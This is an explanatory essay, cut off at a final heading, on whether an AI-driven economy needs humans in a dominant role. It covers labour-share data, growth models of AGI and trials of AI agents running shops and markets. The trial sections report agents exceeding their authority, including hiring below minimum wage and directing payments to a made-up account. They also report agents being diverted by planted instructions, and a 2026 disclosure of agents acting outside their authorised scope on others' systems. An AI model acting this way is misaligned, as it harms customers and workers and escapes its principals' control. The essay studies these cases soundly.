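# Does an AI-driven economy need humans in a dominant role, and how do people adapt to AI as an economic participant?

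## What would it mean for humans to keep a dominant economic role?

An economy is how a society produces goods and services and decides who gets them. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking this involved. They worked in firms, owned them, and chose what to buy from them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to change that, because software can now do some tasks that used to need a person's judgement, including purchasing and management. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether an economy needs people at its centre, and whether people would live well in one that did not.

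An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. An agent restocking a shop might compare suppliers, negotiate a price and place the order on behalf of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. An embodied AI system acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI able to do all the economically valuable work that people do, including plumbing and nursing as well as accountancy. No system meets that definition yet, but the question of economic roles already arises, because an AI agent that handles a firm's purchasing has taken over a decision even if every worker in the firm is human.

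### Four roles that usually go together

People as a group could be dominant in an economy by supplying most of the work, doing most of the buying, owning most of the wealth, or making most of the decisions. These roles can be separate, as they already are in individual lives.

A retired bus driver who lives on dividends from an index fund is no longer a worker, but she is still a buyer and an owner. She has little say over how her capital is used, since the fund's managers vote her shares. Her nephew stacks shelves and has no savings, so he works and buys but owns almost nothing. A hospital purchasing manager decides how to spend millions of dollars that belong to somebody else.

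The bus driver can live as she does because other people work. If machines did all the work, an entire population could in principle live the same way, producing nothing and spending as much as before. The difficulty is how they would get their shares. For most people, the other economic roles depend on work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence by small steps, illustrates this with a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas produce it, and the customer can pay for it mainly because she does useful work somewhere else. The economist Anton Korinek makes a similar point in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. He writes that labour is the factor that limits production, the main source of most people's income, and the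 main way working-age people spend their time. If work loses its market value, people lose that income unless something else replaces it.

### Measuring the roles

The usual measure of people's role as workers is the labour share, the part of national income people receive as pay for work. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of US GDP and say it has been "remarkably stable" for over a century. They repeat one of the "stylised facts" about growth that the economist Nicholas Kaldor set out in 1961.

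The latest official figures fit that description poorly. The labour share in US nonfarm business was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The first estimates for the previous two quarters were also record lows. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported 54.1% for the first quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 52.9% for the second. For 53.0% to be a record low, the Bureau must have since revised the 52.9% upward, so differences of a few tenths of a point between quarters mean very little.

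The longer decline is firmer. The labour share is total pay divided by the money value of output. Dividing both by the quantity of output gives an equivalent form:

labour share = labour cost per unit of output ÷ price per unit of output

The Bureau publishes both terms as indexes that equal 100 in 2017. For the business sector in the second quarter of 2026, they stood at 124.1 and 132.5, a ratio of 0.937, so the share was about 6% below its 2017 level. The ratio for 2024 was 0.967, so roughly half of the fall came after that year. Working back from 52.9% gives a 2017 share of about 56 or 57%. The share was therefore already under 60% well before firms could buy AI agents, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. This comparison goes back only to 2017, so it doesn't show how far the share moved between 2000 and 2017.

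The recent part of the fall in the labour share is not clearly due to AI either. In the second quarter of 2026, business prices rose at an annual rate of 7.1%, while labour cost per unit of output rose at 1.3%. When inflation jumps and wages have not caught up, the labour share falls whether or not firms are using AI.

The 60% figure is for the whole economy, whereas the Bureau's series covers only nonfarm business, about 76% of GDP in 2025. The series leaves out government, where output is largely pay, and owner-occupied housing, where hardly any of it is. The Bureau also estimates what the self-employed earn for their labour by assuming that they make the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. The gap between 60% and 53% is therefore partly due to different definitions. The difference in definitions doesn't affect the record low, which compares the series with its own past. Kaldor's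 constant no longer describes American business, though it may still be a fair summary of the long run.

Pay can rise while labour's share of income falls, if output grows faster than pay. The Tribune reported that over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 2.1% and hourly pay after inflation by 1.0%. The labour share also does not directly measure who does the work. People could do every task in an economy and still receive only 45% of its income if landlords and monopolists took the rest. A share below half would therefore not by itself show that machines had become the main workers.

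Household consumption as a share of GDP measures people's role as buyers. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 70% for the United States. A Japanese-language report on the Commerce Department's figures for the third quarter of 2026, HeadTopics' *米国2026年7-9月期GDP改定値、AI関連消費と設備投資で4.3%増に上方修正* (2026), puts it at more than two-thirds. Consumption was growing at an annual rate of 4.2%. Business investment was growing about five times as fast, at 21.8%, though from a much smaller base. It was the third quarter in a row of double-digit growth in business investment.

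The same report adds that high-income households were leading consumption after a rising stock market increased their wealth, while other households drew down savings. Some of the buying in the US economy therefore already depends on what people own rather than on their work, as the bus driver's does. Household consumption statistics also don't record who chose a purchase, so they would stay the same if an AI agent picked a family's groceries.

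Ownership is harder to interpret. Humans own the economy today because the law recognises people and organisations as owners, but not software. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems might one day "effectively own themselves". Unless that happens, it is more informative to look at how ownership is distributed among people. Economists usually measure this by how much of the nation's wealth each group of households holds, counting shares, land, homes and businesses. A country in which a thousand people owned every machine would count as entirely human-owned, even though everyone else owned none of the machines.

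The natural test of people's role as decision-makers is who authorises spending, but no headline statistic measures this. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) separates autonomy as a capability, meaning that a system can make sound decisions with little oversight, from autonomy as a right, meaning that somebody has given it authority to allocate resources and act. A system can have either without the other; a mediocre one may, for example, have a company credit card. People's economic role is affected by the authority systems are given, rather than by their capability alone.

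Kulveit and colleagues judge that individual people still guide most economic activity, and that algorithms have taken over only a small number of choices, in product recommendation, trading and logistics. That seems right, although they give no figure. But looking at who formally approves decisions probably overstates human control. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, pointed to programs that screen applicants for jobs, schools and loans, and to others that influence what people read, watch and buy. A manager who approves the top option on a software-ranked list has authorised the purchase, but it is less clear how much of the decision was hers.

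### What sets the price of a person's work

Whether the labour share could keep falling, even towards zero, depends on what makes labour valuable. Two terms from economics help explain this. Capital here means the machines, buildings and software that people use to make other things. The marginal product of something is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same.

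Suppose a bakery hires another baker and earns $200 more a day after paying for flour. That $200 is the value of her marginal product. The owner would lose money by paying her more than that, and competition from other bakeries pushes her wage up towards it. Now suppose a robot that bakes equally well rents for $30 a day, including the compute (computing capacity) its AI system needs. The baker is as skilled as before, but hiring her instead of the robot saves the owner only $30 a day, so her wage cannot stay far above that for long.

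The example assumes that the robot is a perfect substitute, so customers don't care who made the bread, and that bakeries can rent as many robots as they like at that price. Much of the disagreement about work in an AI economy is about one of these assumptions.

In the NBER summary, Korinek places the second assumption in historical context. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce factor. Population could grow to the limit of what the land could feed, so labour was plentiful and cheap. Industry then made capital reproducible: people could build more machines and factories, but they could not increase the number of workers as quickly. Labour became scarce, which raised wages and living standards, and living standards in advanced economies have since grown about twentyfold. If AI systems and robots can do what workers do, labour becomes reproducible too, and Korinek expects it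 to lose its special position as the scarce factor. The scarce factors would then be whatever people and machines still cannot make more of, such as land, raw materials and perhaps energy. He presents this as a first approximation, and it applies to AI that has mastered human work in general, which is a much stronger condition than being good at many parts of it.

### Tools or participants

In the bakery example, the robot was capital, and the $30 went to its owner. Economists usually describe machines this way, but Korinek's 2018 presentation also includes an alternative.

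Economists ordinarily describe people as agents and machines as objects. People consume, supply labour and have preferences, while machines absorb investment, supply capital services and behave as their technology determines. An alternative is to describe both as entities that use resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and that supply services in return. A data centre's electricity bill is a business cost under the first description but looks more like a grocery bill under the second. Korinek notes that absorbing resources in this way does not require consciousness, so the second description does not imply that machines have feelings or deserve rights.

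Yang and Zhai make a similar distinction between kinds of AI agents. They expect most to remain tools among the assets of an owner, who controls their activation, energy supply and eventual shutdown. An agent built to survive would instead hold its own resources and might compete with people for more. They think such designs are unlikely to predominate because they have limited economic use and carry considerable risk. This is a forecast about what people will choose to build, and it does not rule out agents gradually shifting from one kind to the other.

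Such a drift could happen without any change in legal ownership. Suppose an investor's AI agents trade at a profit and spend it on compute to run more agents. If she withdraws money and spends it, the agents are plainly her tools. But if she never does, because money earns more in the business than outside it, the agents use the resources year after year while she owns the business only on paper. The agents are still legally her tools, but calling them economic participants better describes how the resources are used.

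### What "requires" can mean

People who claim that an AI economy needs humans in a dominant role may mean that it could not function otherwise, because production would stall without human workers or goods would go unsold without human customers. This is a claim about mechanism, so one sound counterexample would refute it. Korinek offers one, a model in which an economy made up only of machines is feasible. Even if an economy could run without people, though, it might still be very unlikely to end up that way.

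A different claim is that the economy would keep functioning but stop serving people. For example, data centres could use their earnings to pay for power stations that supply more data centres. GDP would count all of this as output and could grow quickly. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry. They think the economy serves people tolerably well today because it depends on them. People influence it deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and buying choices, and also without trying, because firms need staff and customers. Both kinds of influence weaken as the economy depends less on people. The result might be relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy, or absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

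One objection is that an economy can support people it doesn't depend on. Governments already support children and pensioners, who produce little. Kulveit and colleagues answer that governments depend on people too, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to what its citizens want. This answer is partly persuasive, but it makes the claim as much about politics as economics, so no model of production can settle it.

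Finally, the claim may be that people ought to stay dominant whatever this does to output. Someone who holds this view might accept slower growth in exchange for self-government, much as nations have preferred independence to efficient rule by foreigners. Productivity figures can help her estimate how much growth she would give up, but not decide whether giving it up is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues lean this way when they write that it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct economic resources, even if nobody's quality of life fell below its present level.

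Someone can consistently reject the claim about functioning and accept the other two. The claims are also easy to confuse, for instance by treating a proof that output could grow without human workers as good news for the workers. The bus driver with the index fund shows that the questions are separate. The economy can function without her, and it serves her well as long as her dividends arrive, but she might still want a say in how it is run.

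## How far have AI agents and robots entered economic life?

A firm uses AI when its accountant asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule, and delegates to AI when it lets an agent choose and pay suppliers. Either can change how much human work the firm needs, but only delegation moves a decision from a person to a machine. Most statistics count use, so they show how common AI has become but not how much firms delegate to it.

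### Use is easier to count than delegation

The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or an agent runs the whole warehouse, and a corner shop counts as much as a bank, so the share is a poor guide to how much of the economy's work involves AI.

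Large firms have gone further. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents beyond small pilot projects, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37%. The benefits may be slow to arrive, or competition may pass them on to customers, since a saving that every rival also makes tends to lower prices rather than raise profits. Because McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, its finding that the share reporting a profit effect stayed flat is more persuasive than its finding that adoption grew.

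Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an estimate that comes closer to measuring delegation. It says Claude "leads" 26% of the work in the company's AI research and development, as Reuters reported in September 2026 in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. That figure is for August, up from below 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The company also benefits if customers believe that Claude can do such work. Even if the number is right, it covers one AI developer, where much of the work is writing and testing software, and the share might be very different at a hospital or a building firm.

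In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) tried to assess the worldwide shift toward an agentic economy, which they define as one where people share economic action with AI agents, robots and automated protocols. Their indicators are investment in AI, adoption surveys, counts of industrial robots, data centre electricity use, and projections of jobs gained and lost. Corporate investment in AI, for example, was $252.3 billion in 2024. They sensibly keep the adoption surveys separate, because each covers different firms and defines AI differently.

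These are mostly measures of what an agentic economy would need. A data centre's power use, for example, doesn't reveal whether its models are writing poems or ordering steel. Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge that they do not directly measure full delegation to agents. Doing so would require records from inside firms of which tasks they have handed over, what the errors cost and how often a person steps in. They add that no such data exist on a global scale.

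Robot counts have a similar weakness. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, tracks how many robots factories install each year and the total stock in operation. The stock is the better measure of how much work machines can do, because robots keep working for years after installation. But it includes machines that make no decisions, such as a welding arm that repeats one programmed movement. Gondauri and Batiashvili therefore treat industrial robots as a lasting capacity for physical action and not as autonomous agents. Sales of humanoid robots can also mislead, since a robot that a laboratory buys for research counts as a sale but does no paid work.

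### Agents in charge of a shop

Trials give a closer view of delegation because the organisers know exactly which decisions they handed over. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, put an agent in charge of a tiny shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler without telling the agent.

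The shop lost money over about a month. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online, but Claudius didn't take up the offer and said it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, for less than it had paid for them. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a time, it also told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

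The shop did better in a later phase, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Newer models ran it with a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and it rarely had a week with a loss. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering customers. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic. The improvement was also partly due to customers growing tired of pestering it for deals.

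Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new chief executive tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and it approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. This matters for firms that plan to have one agent check another, because two copies of a model lack the differences in experience that two people can have.

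Outsiders tested the system harder than colleagues did. When the same team placed a vending agent in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

Andon Labs moved on to a full-sized shop in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month. It then gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run the business. Luna picked the goods, set prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. It could not unlock the door or stock the shelves, so it hired two people to do that. The two earn $22 to $24 an hour, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on The New York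 Times.

### What the shops earned

etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of Luna's $100,000 remained after five months. Sales had brought in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about the same. Sales averaged roughly $130 a day, which covered a little over half of the rent. Luna had estimated early on that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

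The full loss must be larger than the missing $40,000. If the budget fell by $40,000 while $20,000 came in, the shop spent about $60,000 from that budget. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI bill to $20,000. That would leave about $2,500 for stock, decoration and five months of wages, which is far too little, so Andon Labs must have paid some of the bills from other funds.

The cost of the AI matters for the argument about wages. In the bakery example, a robot held down the baker's pay because it did equally good work for $30 a day. Luna's bill was about $4,000 a month, enough to pay an assistant $24 an hour for 167 hours, close to a full-time month. At that price, an agent does not undercut a human shop manager by much, if at all, and Luna managed badly. A cheaper model could quickly change this comparison, though, because the AI bill would fall while rent and wages stayed the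 same.

A Stockholm café that Andon Labs set up under another agent, Mona, has a similar problem. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's token costs, the fees for the text the model reads and writes, equal or exceed the café's revenue.

A human manager with fewer than 10 sales a day would probably lose money too. Many new shops fail, and none of these trials included a comparable shop run by a person, so we can't tell how much of the loss was the agent's fault. The trials do show that an agent can keep a small business open for months with human help.

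### Typical mistakes

Some of the errors came from ignorance of the physical premises. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona, in its first weeks, ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. Luna ordered 1,000 paper toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale in the shop.

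Other errors came from poor memory and poor commercial judgement. Mistakes in Luna's staff rota closed the shop for several days. Luna also charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. Claudius had charged too little, so generosity alone does not explain the agents' pricing errors.

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's problems arose because the model was trained to be helpful, which led it to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that more ruthless models had earned more in the company's tests, but he also regarded Luna's kindness to its staff as a good thing. An agent tuned for profit may therefore run a shop better but treat its staff worse.

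People started the process that led to Luna's first dismissal of a worker, approved the result and remained responsible for it, so saying that "an AI fired a worker" overstates Luna's part. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and judge whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and has stepped in several times when Luna overlooked employment law.

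### Agents trading with each other

In the shops, agents sold mainly to people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) later tested a market with agents on both sides. In short interviews, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each received a $100 budget. For a week, their agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking them for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then exchanged the actual goods.

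Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12, but people with the weaker agent hardly noticed. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for the asking price. People still had some influence, since sellers who demanded more in their interviews generally got more.

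This was a friendly market of colleagues who had volunteered. Microsoft researchers built a less friendly one with no real money or goods. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an AI agent acting for each. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves a particular dish and has outdoor seating. It could search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

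utility = value × fit − price

where value is twice the average price of what the customer wants, and fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose the dish costs $11 on average, so that its value is $22. An agent that pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains its customer $12. If it pays $10 at one without outdoor seating, the customer is $10 worse off, because the meal counts for nothing.

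When each agent received the three best-matching businesses, two of the models brought the customers' total gain close to the maximum. Agents that had to write their own searches did worse. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 also cut the total gain, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses however long the list was, so they made little use of their supposed ability to compare far more options than a person would.

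Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave an offer a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the figure for one of their own cases, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, works out at about 4.5. Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better. But if businesses learn that agents buy this way, they have more reason to spend money on replying quickly than on improving their food.

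The researchers also let businesses cheat with fake awards, invented reviews and text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4o and some smaller models were much easier to fool, and disguised instructions often diverted all their payments to the cheating business. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages probably don't describe the agents on sale now. The experiment is better evidence that these problems can occur in a market than of how often they will.

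Google has worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment protocol for AI agents. The protocol uses signed "mandates" to record what a person has authorised. The number of partners shows that payment companies expect agents to shop, but not how much agents buy. Companies that sell such systems have an interest in large forecasts. In Project Deal, agents actually spent $4,000, which is less than Luna's AI bill for five weeks.

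### Permission and access

In Project Deal, the agents could commit the people they represented to a sale without asking them. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no means of paying suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase, whereas Luna had a credit card. These differences came from the organisers' choices, not the agents' skill, which fits Yang and Zhai's distinction between being able to decide and having the authority to do so.

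In practice, an agent's powers also depend on which systems it can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had acted outside their authorised scope on real systems belonging to other organisations. Some of these incidents happened in security tests, where developers have a model attempt hacking, so they can't be used to estimate how often a purchasing agent would exceed its limits. They do show that telling an agent to stay within limits is not enough when its network access extends beyond them. For example, an agent told to spend no more than $500 could still overspend unless its payment card declines anything above that amount.

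Project Vend had milder versions of the problem. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee work as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire. Another time, both Claudius and its AI chief executive were ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

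Agents can also take orders from people who have no right to give them. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, a member of staff falsely claimed to have many colleagues' votes. Claudius accepted the claim and announced that a human employee had become head of the business. The organisers had to take back control. Human clerks fall for such tricks too, which is why firms use spending limits and second signatures. Claudius's lack of access to payments similarly protected the business even when the agent made poor decisions.

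### Which roles have shrunk

The labour share, one official measure of people's role as workers, has fallen, though AI explains at most part of the fall. The trials give little sign that human work has become unnecessary, since people stocked every shelf, served the coffee and repaired many of the agents' mistakes. Software research at Anthropic may be an exception, if the company's own ratings are right.

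The same ratings are the clearest numerical sign that people are making fewer of the decisions. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, even if the rating method is generous. Outside AI companies, McKinsey's figures suggest that many large firms are handing tasks to agents, but they don't measure how many decisions the firms are handing over too. People's decision-making role has therefore shrunk in some firms, but nobody has measured by how much across the whole economy.

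People's role as buyers has not measurably shrunk. Households still do most of the buying in the US economy, and the agents in Project Deal spent their principals' money on things they thought their principals would like. One employee did let an agent buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. People's role as owners has not measurably shrunk because of AI systems either. Luna can spend from its budget and has applied for a loan, but the lease belongs to Andon Labs, which will owe the rent whether or not the shop makes a profit.

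## Can an economy grow without human workers?

People still stocked the shelves in the trial shops, so those trials can't show what would happen if AI systems did all the work. Economists study that case with models. In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AGI exists and that compute keeps expanding. In his model, the economy can keep growing without human workers. People would still earn wages, but these would become a vanishingly small share of national income.

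### Work by people and work by compute

Restrepo starts with a list of every kind of work that has economic value. He calls any one kind ω (omega). The amount of it that the economy completes is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) ÷ α(ω)

For each kind of work ω, L(ω) is the amount people do, Q(ω) is the compute used for it, and α(ω) is the compute an AI system needs to match one unit of human work. If matching an hour of bookkeeping takes 50 units of compute, then 500 units replace ten hours. Total output, Y, depends on the amounts of all the kinds of work. Restrepo leaves the exact relationship open but assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

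AGI here means that α(ω), the compute needed to replace human labor in work ω, is finite for every kind of work, though it may be too large for the AI system to be worth using. Restrepo includes physical work by counting the energy robots use as compute. He also assumes that enough extra compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, for example in therapy. That is doubtful where customers specifically want a person.

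Restrepo's model divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. If the amount of some bottleneck work stays fixed while the rest of the economy grows, either growth stalls or the value of an extra unit of that work rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at its present level without either effect. His examples include hospitality, design and customer support, and he suspects that academic economics belongs there too. He offers all of these only as illustrations, because the boundary depends on what people will want in the future.

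### Why AI systems take over the bottlenecks

In his conference slides, Restrepo uses bread and wine to explain the next step. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a meal consists of one loaf and one bottle, and each of 100 people can make either a loaf or a bottle in a day. An AI system needs 2 units of compute to make a loaf and 10 to make a bottle.

Without compute, half the people bake, half make wine, and the economy produces 50 meals a day. With 200 units of compute, AI systems can bake 100 loaves while everybody makes wine, which gives 100 meals. More bread is then useless without more wine, so further compute can raise output only if AI systems make wine too. Once they do, each extra meal takes 12 units of compute, and output can grow as long as compute does.

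The same reasoning applies to any bottleneck. If only people did some essential kind of work, its value would keep rising as the rest of the economy expanded, until using AI systems for it became profitable too. People may keep doing this work alongside AI, as the winemakers do. Supplementary work can remain entirely human because growth doesn't depend on more of it.

Once compute exceeds 200 units in the example, output is

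meals = (Q + 10 × 100) ÷ 12

Each of the 100 winemakers counts as 10 units of compute, because that is how much her work saves. Before this point, bread and wine production each limited what the other could achieve. Now people and compute simply add to each other. Restrepo shows that any economy meeting his assumptions ends up with an equation of this form:

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU(s)H(s)) + N

Q is the economy's total compute, s is a type of skill, and H(s) is the number of people who have it. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one of those people in the work they can do that requires the most compute. Σ sums over the skills that compete directly with AI systems. A is the output from one more unit of compute, which is one twelfth of a meal in the example. N is the contribution of everyone else, whose skills are best suited to supplementary work that AI systems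 don't do. The example has no such work, so N is zero.

### Steady wages in a growing economy

A worker whose skills compete with AI systems earns A × CEU(s), the value of the compute she saves. For a winemaker that is 10/12, or about 0.83 of a meal a day. Her wage is above zero because an employer who replaces her has to take compute away from something else. As with the baker and the robot, her wage can't exceed the cost of replacing her. People in supplementary work earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, since otherwise firms would automate their jobs too. Their work may be stable, but their pay doesn't keep up with economic growth.

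With 11,000 units of compute, the example economy produces 1,000 meals a day and pays about 83 of them in wages, a labour share of 8.3%. With about 1.2 million units it produces 100,000 meals, and the labour share is below 0.1%. Nobody is paid less in the second case, but almost all the new income goes to whoever owns the compute.

Growth could be faster still if AI systems also did scientific research, because better technology raises the output of every unit of compute. Restrepo finds that output would then grow (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β were 2 and compute grew by 20% a year, output would grow by 30%. Output growth would become explosive only if compute growth did. The formula does not include population, so output could keep growing even if the population shrank.

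### How many doublings?

In Restrepo's model, the labour share has a ceiling once AI systems do all the bottleneck work:

ceiling = human compute ÷ (Q + human compute)

Human compute is the sum of everybody's compute-equivalent units. Restrepo bases his figure on estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which gives a total of 8 × 10²⁴ to 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second for eight billion people. He puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹, so human compute is 8,000 to 8 million times larger. Computing capacity would have to double about 13 times to match the low estimate and 23 times to match the high one.

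His figure for world compute relies on a 2023 estimate and is now too low. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 20.2 million Nvidia H100s at the end of March 2026, in *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). One H100 has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in a low-precision format, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The total is about 4 × 10²² operations a second, which leaves 8 to 18 doublings. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about the brain. By comparison, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its chip estimates a margin of about 1.5 times in either direction, which is less than one doubling.

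Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. If the total stock grew at that pace, it would match human compute somewhere between the end of 2031 and 2039. The ceiling on the labour share would then be 50%, and it would fall quickly after that:

| World compute, operations a second | Ceiling if one person equals 10¹⁵ | Ceiling if one person equals 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
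| 4 × 10²² (March 2026) | 99.5% | over 99.99% |
| 8 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 99.9% |
| 8 × 10²⁷ | 0.1% | 50% |
| 10³⁰ | under 0.001% | 0.8% |

Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the ceiling effectively zero. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a popular account of his model, mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ operations a second as the total for all human brains. That is the upper estimate for a single brain, and if it were the total for all of them, computers would have overtaken humanity long ago.

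This arithmetic is weakest where it uses brains to measure work, because an AI system might need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an estimate that doesn't rely on brains: the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. That number would have to double another six to eight times to reach one agent for every person. Agents can work all night, but they can't do physical work on their own, and today's agents can't do every job, so this is only a rough check. It suggests that the lower end of the range is plausible.

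### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo developed to explain trade, makes many economists doubt that people could lose their place in production. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less to do it than others would. Everybody has one, even people who are worse than others at everything.

The economist and blogger Noah Smith applied the idea to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do everything better than people, but argues that as long as compute is limited, some work won't be worth giving to AI. His example is a medical appointment that is worth $1,000 if an AI system conducts it and $200 if a human doctor does. If the same compute can produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, it makes sense to leave the appointment to the doctor.

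Restrepo replies that Ricardo's principle doesn't require each side to specialise completely. When one country is much larger than its trading partner, the large country produces both goods and sets their prices. In the meal example, people have a comparative advantage in wine and all of them make it, but AI systems make wine too, so the cost of compute determines what a winemaker earns. People still have work, but their labour is no longer scarce enough to be well paid.

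Smith and Restrepo disagree mainly about the value of extra compute. In Smith's example, AI stays out of medicine only while it can do a $2,000 engineering job instead. If compute grows until the next engineering job is worth less than roughly $800, the amount the AI system adds over the human doctor, moving the system into medicine becomes profitable. Smith expects this not to happen, because a richer society will want more of everything, which will keep raising the value of AI's best uses. In Restrepo's model, that value doesn't keep rising. Compute spreads across all the bottlenecks, and each further unit adds the same amount, A. Smith's argument therefore works best if something other than demand limits compute, such as the cost of building chip factories.

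Smith has since stressed that he meant good jobs were possible, not guaranteed. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added a call for laws to keep data centres from taking too much of the land and energy people need. This is a large concession, because human wages would then depend on a political decision about resources.

The economist Wassily Leontief compared human workers to horses, whose role in farming dwindled and then disappeared once tractors arrived. Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things. Smith attributes their decline to competition with motor vehicles for city land and for the time of the people who looked after them. The analogy is good on competition for resources but poor on ownership and political power. Unlike horses, which owned nothing and whose numbers were decided by humans, people can own land and vote for governments that might protect their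 access to it.

### Wages when land is scarce

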